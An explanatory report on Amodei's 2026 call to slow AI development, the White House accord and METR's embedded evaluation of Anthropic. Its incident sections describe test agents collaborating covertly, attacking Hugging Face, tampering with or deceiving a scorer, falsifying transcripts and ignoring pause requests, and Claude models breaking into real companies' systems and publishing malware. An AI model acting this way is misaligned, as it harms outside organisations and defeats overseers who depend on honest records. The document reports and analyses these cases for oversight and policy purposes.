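# Dario Amodei's call to slow AI and admit outside evaluators, the White House accord, and METR's access to Anthropic

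## The events of summer and autumn 2026

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops Claude, a family of general-purpose AI models. Its chief executive is Dario Amodei, one of its founders. In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities, and promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company. On 29 September Anthropic and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes outside audits. On 15 October Anthropic cited both pledges when it announced that it had started to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access close to that of its own employees. These events followed disclosures over the summer that AI systems under test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and at Anthropic had broken into the computers of organisations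 that had no part in the tests.

### Models, agents and evaluators

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Claude models have a name and a number, such as Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5. AI companies also train research models that they never release. A model acts as an AI agent when it works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results, without a person directing each step. A company can run thousands of agents from one model at once. Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, in text called the chain of thought. A transcript combines this text with a record of the agent's actions. Most of the evidence about the events of 2026 comes from transcripts.

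Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. A misaligned system does not have to be hostile. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to keep collecting the same targets for points instead of finishing the course. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it played a large part in the events of July.

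In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting to slow AI development. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of their successors. He wrote that this had started to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. The second was the attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic already published a good deal about the dangers of its own models before these events. According to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company issues a document called a system card with each model release and publishes a Risk Report assessing the risks its models pose every three to six months. The Risk Reports come under the company's own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

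METR had already checked some of that work from outside. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of the February 2026 Risk Report, which contained Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR issued two versions of the review, and the later one covered changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. METR had also run a wider pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR had therefore already worked with all four companies when OpenAI needed an outside investigator in July.

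### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran the models with weaker safeguards than its products have, to measure what they could do. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no route to the internet. A research model for internal use only caused most of the trouble. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part.

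There had been signs during training in May and June, when agents found ways to leave notes for one another on a shared internal service and to reach the internet through it. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of that service in early July did not realize that agents were communicating. OpenAI rebuilt the service, incidentally erasing the notes, and resumed its tests, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

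METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share open-source AI models and datasets.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their test, mainly to look for clues about how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's account gives more weight to agents looking for solutions online, though it also describes their preoccupation with scoring. Many of the agents had impossible tasks because ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally included broken ones. OpenAI counted 198 tasks out of 898 that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. Within hours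 the agents had found a way to produce correct flags without doing the work, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, so they tried to deceive it or tamper with it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

The agents did limited damage. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Agents also gained administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Its monitoring produced an alert on 19 July, eleven days after the new message board appeared and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion. OpenAI connected the alert to the intrusion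 on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day. It restricted access to the research model, delayed some training runs and called the incident a "warning shot".

The agents' cooperation worried people more than the losses. According to METR, some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to produce information for what they called the "collective", and agents joined the attack while noting in their reasoning that it was outside their assignment. They also worked out how to falsify parts of their own transcripts, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. METR's evidence of self-sacrifice partly supports Amodei's description of the agents as "a fanatically devoted collective", but OpenAI also found agents getting in one another's way and ignoring requests to pause.

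Before METR gained access to Anthropic, two of its staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI twice invited them back, the second time to supply a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates under investigation, which did not cover the later break-in to its own infrastructure. It could also remove non-public information before METR published. METR reported that, apart from the redactions noted in the published text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

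In an unusually candid footnote, METR wrote that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected its judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. The transcripts were so long that the team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it called often unreliable. METR published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI, without having seen OpenAI's report. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

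### Four cases at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that on 23 July staff began searching 141,006 test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments without internet access. They stopped all cybersecurity tests that day, had found three cases by the next day, and published them on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a batch that its search had missed. SecurityWeek reported that the batch contained a fourth case, a break-in from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

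In all four cases, Claude was doing the same kind of exercise, in which it had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company's computers. Irregular, an outside contractor, had built the tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

Anthropic judged in July that Claude Opus 4.7 had done the most damage. In four runs it came upon a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and attacked it, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In one of those runs it downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The upload stayed online for about an hour, during which 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that inspect new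 uploads, but one of them leaked credentials that Claude used to enter that firm's live database.

The other two cases involved models that nobody outside the company had used in that form. An internal research model lost contact with its assigned target, which had shut down on schedule. It then broke into unrelated organisations' systems before it recognised a real company and stopped. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its target and tried to end the task, but the command failed. It then gained administrator access to an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information.

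None of the organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed anything.

At first Anthropic mostly blamed the set-up. It called the three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, saying Claude had been misinformed about its surroundings and had mistaken real systems for fake ones. On 9 September Anthropic withdrew much of that defence and said it had also found faults in the models, namely biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing) and recklessness in pursuing the task.

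The experiments behind this change of mind are fairly persuasive, at least for Mythos 5. Researchers gave fresh copies of the model the material it had received during the incident, one piece at a time, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly stated this in about 1% of its steps. When the researchers replayed the episode with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model mentioned that possibility more often but went ahead at much the same rate. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package as planned.

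The internal research model also looked worse on closer examination. In July, Anthropic had found it reassuring that its most recent model stopped on its own. When researchers replayed that moment many times, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. Anthropic leaves open the possibility that it would have stopped later in more of them.

Some differences from the OpenAI case count in Anthropic's favour. Each run involved a single copy of Claude, and the company found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It still called the incidents serious and conceded that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests modelled on the incidents. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus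 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30% of trials. Anthropic is unsure how far simulation results apply to real systems.

By 9 September the company had also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four cases. The agreement had an initial term of eight weeks and gave METR access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees, whom Anthropic would allow to share confidential information. Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September.

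### From September to December

In the essay, Amodei urged every frontier AI company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the Accord's wording on models that hack or access systems in unintended ways to the incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed, and to a similar disclosure by Meta.

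More cases followed, though they were milder. On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had, among other things, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or a token. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

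Six days later, Anthropic published its announcement about METR, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR's team had six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR released two publications on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers part of the Risk Report from August.

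| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces employee-like access for a METR team |
| 20 October | METR publishes a review |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic and its review of part of the August Risk Report |
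| End of November | Amodei publishes a second essay |
| 3 December | The White House announces deadlines for the companies that signed the Accord |

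## What Amodei means by slowing AI development

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean limiting how fast AI models gain capabilities, so that work on preventing their risks can keep up. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard new models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Progress would still seem fast. He gave no figure for how fast is too fast.

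Amodei has changed his mind about slowing AI development. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he already regarded AI as a threat to human existence, but thought slowing it down was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. He still worries about autocracies, and in his September essay he made that concern a condition on how far the slowdown may go.

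### Pacing, pausing and delaying a release

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press report (Huamani and Chan, 2026), quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as writing that AI progress will stay rapid "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", since safety cases and monitoring have significant costs. (A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.) In this sense, slowing is a side effect of doing safety work properly. Amodei wants that too, but he also wants companies to agree on explicit limits to the rate of progress, which someone could reject while still accepting the side effect.

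A pause stops development altogether for a time. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that people can build AI safely. On 7 December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. This is not a complete reversal. He objects to a pause that only one side observes, and the September essay already included a pause as the most ambitious of several possible agreements between governments.

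Amodei also opposes a ban on artificial superintelligence. A bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would impose one, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Amodei said of the bill that a complete ban would forfeit the medical breakthroughs he hopes for, according to 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, a Chinese account of his CBS interview on 13 September.

Delaying a release is different again, because the company can keep using the finished model internally and start training the next one. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that, in the week before the essay, OpenAI postponed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards. If AI is speeding up AI research, an unreleased model still adds to the speed. The model that caused most of the trouble at Hugging Face was also one that OpenAI kept for internal use, so delaying a launch would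 not have prevented any of the trouble there.

Amodei wants each generation of models to be safe enough, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic CEO警告：AI发展太快了，现在必须减速*, a Chinese summary of the same interview. He does not want companies to stop launching advanced models, but he told CBS that they might agree on how often they release models as well as on safety standards.

### The argument and its weak points

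The case for pacing rests on five claims:

1. AI systems now speed up the development of AI.
2. The attack on Hugging Face showed that misaligned agents can act together.
3. More capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months.
4. Extra time would make AI safer now, as it would not have in 2023.
5. If companies coordinate, they can gain this time without giving up the American lead in AI.

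Amodei dates the acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026 and attributes it primarily to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. As evidence, he links to accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had plans to sell shares to the public, and both stood to gain from appearing to progress quickly. Faster progress also would not show that AI is the main cause, since more computing power or fiercer competition could produce a similar jump. A company's own impression of its speed does not distinguish between these causes.

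Amodei could reply that if capabilities are outrunning safety work, the danger is much the same whatever the cause. That is right, but the remedy depends on the cause. A cap on a company's use of AI in its own research would slow progress substantially only if AI contributes a large share of that progress. METR tried to measure that share at Anthropic in October.

The evidence that misaligned agents can organise themselves is strong but narrow. It comes mainly from one OpenAI test, whose weakened safeguards and impossible tasks were almost designed to bring out cheating. Amodei answers that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. But each Anthropic run involved a single copy of Claude, so those cases show recklessness and can't show whether agents act together. The OpenAI test is enough to prove that this can happen, but it gives little indication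 of how often to expect it.

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under an attacker's remote control. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of his essay, between March and September 2027, a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, and that this might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He gives no calculation for the estimate, and some reports turned his worry about what agents could do into a prediction of what they will do.

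His scenario assumes greater capability with "a similar level of misalignment", and the assumption about misalignment could be wrong. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, its newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 had. If alignment improves as capability grows, the swarm of 2027 may be better behaved as well as more capable. Defenders will also have better AI, and Amodei wrote in November that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defence.

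Neither point is very reassuring, because the newer models still misbehaved in about 30% of the simulated trials. As a crude estimate, that rate would mean about 360 misbehaving agents in a group the size of OpenAI's 1,200. A fall in the rate also helps little if the number and skill of the agents rise faster. The objection does weaken the timetable, which depends on trends in alignment that Amodei did not estimate.

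**What to do with the time.** In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying their alignment was like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can cheat, manipulate and attack computers, so researchers can study these behaviors directly. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment. The delay would also give the public time to decide how it wants to use the technology.

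His analogy also supports an objection to his argument. If the models of 2028 differ from today's as much as today's differ from those of 2023, what researchers learn now may not apply to them, and researchers will want another year or two then. The best reply is that the faults he fears have already appeared, so researchers can already work on methods for detecting and removing them. It is unclear how well those methods will work on more capable models.

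Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Amodei's position depends on believing that good engineering and moderate caution can bring the risks down to an acceptable level, and that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. On that view, a year of extra time under the same standards helps much less than Amodei supposes.

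According to 功夫财经's *三大巨头，紧急刹车* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the essay, democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of China. If they slowed down more, Chinese projects would take the lead, which Amodei considers a serious risk to national security. If American companies were nine months ahead, for example, they could spend up to nine months on safety without falling behind, provided that Chinese developers did not speed up.

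Amodei wants the United States to have more time to slow down without losing its lead over China. He asks Washington to withhold advanced chips from China and to act against chip smuggling, the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs. He thinks full enforcement would let the United States widen its lead considerably over three to five years, but his worry about botnets concerns the next 6 to 12 months. Unless the lead is already long, much of the year or two he hopes for would have to come from China slowing down as well.

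Commentators disagree about how long the lead is and whether it deserves this much weight. 凤凰网's *AI巨头们要减速，华尔街和特朗普都不答应* (2026), a Chinese digest of Bloomberg's reporting, says the lead is narrowing and that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers show no sign of slowing down. Mowshowitz, usually a critic, sides with Amodei and thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

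Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions the idea of a lead. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the lead consists of, and how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also count. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of those, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it. This last point is a difficulty for Amodei, whose essay is about losing control of AI. If the lead is worth less than he assumes, or its value is less clear, there is more reason to slow down. Bauschard's objection, if it succeeds, therefore weakens the limit Amodei puts on pacing but not the case for pacing.

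### Who has to act

Amodei's plan has three steps, from what one company can do to what requires most of the world, and he said they don't have to happen strictly in order.

The first step is for companies to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed itself to this alone and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. Amodei considers it the key to any agreement on pacing, because companies will not trust one another's promises to slow down unless someone on the inside can check them. He compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. In 龙's account, the CBS interviewer asks whether inspectors could keep up with such fast-moving technology. Amodei replies that they could tell companies what speed they can keep up with, and that this could become one of the limits on the rate of progress. This was a remark in an interview,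 and he did not promise that Anthropic would slow down whenever its evaluators fell behind.

Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and limits on what Amodei calls "unchecked AI progress". 新智元's *Dario提全球AI限速三步计划！奥特曼马斯克第一时间支持* (2026), a Chinese summary of the essay, explains how this could work. Companies would agree on capability checkpoints, and a company whose model passed one would have to produce matching evidence of safety before going further. For example, if a model could break out of most common isolated test environments, its developer would first have to show that it will not readily escape its sandbox or take over large numbers of machines. Amodei also raises the possibility of limiting computing power for training, training methods, and how fast companies use AI to develop AI. He would like the US government to eventually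 extend the rules to every frontier company.

The checkpoints tie the speed of development to evidence, which makes them more flexible than a fixed timetable. They also depend heavily on the tests. A company with a poor test could pass a checkpoint that should have stopped it, and Anthropic has already conceded that its pre-release checks missed the misalignment in its own incidents.

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact among the leading AI companies to improve their products more slowly looks much like one. Agreeing on how to test for dangerous abilities carries less legal risk than agreeing on how fast to improve. Amodei therefore says that the more effective forms of coordination will need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an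 antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until Washington provides leadership. Altman also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before addressing safety. That is plausible for safeguards and monitoring, which a company can adopt by itself, but much less plausible for an agreement among companies to slow down.

Disagreement, as well as the law, keeps the companies from acting together. 虎嗅网's *曾经拼命加速的AI巨头，终于开始怕AI了* (2026), a Chinese report, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing an industry standards body in private since July without reaching agreement. Amodei wanted government to have the power to block the release of unsafe models. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, preferred something like FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, and Altman leaned towards letting the laboratories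 start on their own.

The last step is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, which in practice mostly means the United States and China. Huamani and Chan describe four levels of agreement, in order of difficulty:

- a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons;
- tests of models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, possibly through a global standards body;
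- a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement;
- "full pacing, or even 'pause'", under which governments would substantially limit the overall rate of AI development.

Amodei's speed limit draws on the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. He argues that a country slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast loses little strategic advantage and may gain a lot of safety. Compliance would be harder to verify than it was for missiles, which sit in silos where satellites can count them. A government would have to establish what software is running inside another country's data centres and how much of that country's research AI is doing. Amodei accepts that verification is a serious challenge.

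Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, replies that a workable pact would need only shared warning signs and brakes that both sides can enforce, not trust. This addresses the political problem more than the measurement problem, since each side would still need enough confidence that the other was holding back.

Amodei's two requests of Washington also conflict, at least in Beijing's view. He wants the United States to negotiate with China and, meanwhile, to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported the Chinese commerce ministry's hostile response within two days of the essay. A few days later, ABC News carried an Associated Press report, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), that each country sees the other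 as the problem. Still, in his November essay Amodei applauded the White House for steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would fall well short of even the easiest of his four levels, but it would give the two governments a channel for discussing the sort of event that alarmed him.

### What binds Anthropic now

The only part of the plan that binds Anthropic now is its public promise to give embedded evaluators access, which no law enforces. Anthropic did not commit in the September essay to training smaller models or waiting longer between them. The steps that would limit the rate of progress need other companies or governments, so the essay sets no speed limit on Anthropic itself. In November, Amodei made speed limits one of his principles for legislation and also listed some voluntary measures.

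Puel describes the September promise as the first time a laboratory has committed to unilateral measures, and considers the measures modest. Both judgments seem fair. Evaluators may slow a company down indirectly by finding faults that it then has to fix, but how much depends on what they find and whether the company listens.

Anthropic had already explained why it would not go further alone. The education writer Stephen Downes, in a commentary on Amodei's essay, recalled the company's earlier view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. Downes doubted that the proposed measures address the danger at all. The company's reasoning is sound if its rivals would not follow, but it is weaker for smaller delays and once the heads of the main rivals have publicly agreed that everyone should slow down.

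Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, suggested a harder test, 凤凰网 reported. He said Anthropic would be slowing down in earnest if it postponed its share sale or announced six months without pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Amodei promised neither. He did not need to by his own definition, since pacing allows training to continue, and he has insisted that it does not mean cutting investment. Luria's test is therefore for a halt, but it shows how little an outsider could have checked in September.

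### First reactions

Altman replied on the day the essay appeared. According to *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, and promised that it would admit evaluators on the same terms. He told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slower development, and said that it would hold off on selling shares that year. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer SpaceXAI, made no promises, but he wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his view that artificial general intelligence is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons.

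In *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, Parekh (2026) counts Hassabis and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella among those who agreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed slowing down two days before the essay was published.

The Trump administration did not want a slowdown. Donald Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, because whoever wins AI wins. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the country would lose the race if Congress hurried to write rules. But in June, according to Parekh, the administration had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's.

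David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, replied that the companies are the frontier, and that the simplest way not to build superintelligence is for them to agree not to build it. He said that making regulation a condition was like extortion. Amodei would answer that a company that stops alone merely loses its lead to a competitor, and that the leading companies cannot safely agree on a joint limit without legal protection. Sacks still has a point about any measure short of a joint limit.

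Investors responded to the call by selling. On the Monday after the essay, shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by about 13%, and an analyst at Evercore warned that real cuts to research, hiring and capital spending at Anthropic and OpenAI would materially affect financial markets. That gives both companies a reason to slow down only slightly.

Huamani and Chan name the same pressures in their report on the practical obstacles. Competition has produced many of the leaps in AI, both companies were looking ahead to large share sales, and the White House feared losing its edge over China. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told them that a slowdown is possible in theory, but that the cooperation it would require between companies and governments is "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. She suggested that governments hold companies responsible for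 the risks of their technology and limit data centres' access to electricity and water, neither of which would require rivals to trust one another.

Other critics doubted the companies' motives. Trent (2026) argues in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that slowing the frontier protects the companies already there. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country would set the rules for everyone "behind an antitrust waiver". Karpf (2026) thinks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei should not have this much power. Later that month, PBS News reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that several experts and former government evaluators said the two companies seemed to be courting public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight.

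A company can be sincere about a danger and still profit from the remedy, so these suspicions matter for how pacing is designed but do not settle whether it is a good idea. Costly checks on every developer would burden small ones most, while checkpoints for only the most capable models would fall mainly on companies like Anthropic. For the evaluators, the main issue is who controls the arrangement. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that until companies settle their commitments and make them public, independent auditing will be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled".

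## Outside evaluators inside the company: the promise and the terms

An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organisation but works inside an AI company, assessing its models and safety practices. In Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, both in finished models and in the "training pipelines and processes" that produce them.

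The training matters because a finished model's test results can be misleading. If training happened to teach a model to do well on alignment tests, it will pass them whether or not it behaves well elsewhere. An evaluator who receives only the model has little chance of noticing this, but reading the training records and questioning the people who ran the training would improve that chance.

### Testers, auditors and inspectors

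Much outside testing is contract work. A company hands over a finished or nearly finished model, the contractor runs the agreed tests, and the company receives the results. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that parts of this practice grew out of marketing, because developers wanted coding and mathematics scores to advertise. Eric Syphard, the head of AI at Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients, complained that many evaluations measure only performance. They leave out, for example, how often a model writes software with security holes or how much its answers vary. An embedded evaluator should be free to ask about these things without waiting for the company to order a test.

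Financial auditors check a company's accounts against rules written by others, and the law determines which companies need an auditor and who is too close to a company to serve as one. AI is starting to get similar auditors. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AVERI, an organisation that Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. Its founding framework, which has 47 co-authors, defines four levels of audit assurance and argues that a credible audit needs deep and secure access to non-public information. AVERI also backed an Illinois law, signed in July, that requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries.

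METR's staff often have to judge whether a company has done enough, and no rules define what is enough. A compliance auditor, by contrast, checks whether a company did what the rules require.

METR had previously reviewed Anthropic's work without an embedded team. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Such reviewers can tell whether the company's conclusions follow from the evidence it presents, but they cannot look for evidence it overlooked or left out.

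Direct access can turn up much more. In a separate project METR lists among its work, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own engineers had presumably spent longer looking for them.

### The comparison with bank examiners

In October, Anthropic repeated Amodei's comparison with banking. Regulators station examiners at the largest banks, who read internal documents, sit near the people they supervise, and come to know the institution far better than a visitor could. The comparison fits the evaluators' daily work. It also answers the worry that a company with secrets cannot let outsiders in, since banks have secrets too.

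METR lacks the legal powers that bank examiners and their regulators have. The law entitles an examiner to see a bank's records, and the bank cannot send the examiner away for being a nuisance. If the examiner finds something badly wrong, the regulator can order changes, impose fines or restrict the bank's business. Anthropic invited METR's team in, and no law obliges the company to let it stay.

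SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, made this complaint at length four days after Amodei's essay. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR's staff will know Anthropic can throw them out if they don't "play nice", and that Anthropic could have signed an agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers. Gyges adds that bank regulators will send people to prison. That is a little overstated, since prison sentences are up to prosecutors and courts, but a bank employee who lies to an examiner does risk prosecution. If an Anthropic employee misled METR, Anthropic would decide the consequences.

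Gyges goes further and calls the comparison a malicious lie, intended to sabotage regulation. The essay does not support this. Amodei called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies, and in November he made them one of five principles for AI legislation, which someone trying to keep regulators out would be unlikely to do. Still, the comparison makes the present arrangement look better than it is, and a casual reader could easily think that Anthropic had submitted to something like supervision.

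METR is freer than a bank examiner to publish what it finds. Examiners' findings about a particular bank mostly stay confidential, partly because publishing them could start a run. METR's influence comes almost entirely from what customers, investors, journalists and legislators do after reading its reports, so the terms on which it may publish matter more than they would for an official with legal powers.

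### From the September promise to the October terms

Anthropic gave its reasons for the arrangement on 15 October. It wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows this material to evaluators, who report evidence and conclusions to everyone else. It aims to narrow the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

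The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) details the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The table lists them beside the promise in Amodei's essay.

| | Promise of 12 September | Terms of 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| People | A team of outside evaluators, with METR as an example | Six METR staff members |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Company laptops, office space, and internal tools roughly matching those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |
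| Help from employees | Access like an employee's | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks |
| Work | Checking safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, assessing models and training | METR's own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |
| Publication | Evaluators report incidents | METR publishes its assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them |
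| Redaction | Not part of the short statement of the promise | Only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may comment on it |

The terms are more precise than the promise about access. "Employee-like" is vague, because a receptionist and a senior researcher are both employees but are unlikely to be able to open the same files. Anthropic chose its risk assessment teams as the standard, so METR can compare its access with theirs and point out any file that they can open and its own staff cannot.

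The clause about employees is weaker. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR, but they remain free to say little, and a busy researcher might do so without meaning to hide anything. Much of what matters about a safety decision may never be written down, in which case an evaluator depends on someone volunteering, for example, that the team argued about a test result for a week before deciding to ignore it.

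Six people are also very few for a company that employs thousands. Gyges, who wrote before Anthropic gave the figure of six, says that METR has about 35 employees and could not even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it. Six people are about a sixth of that staff. If OpenAI, Google and Meta each admitted a team of the same size, METR would need 24 people, more than two thirds of its staff.

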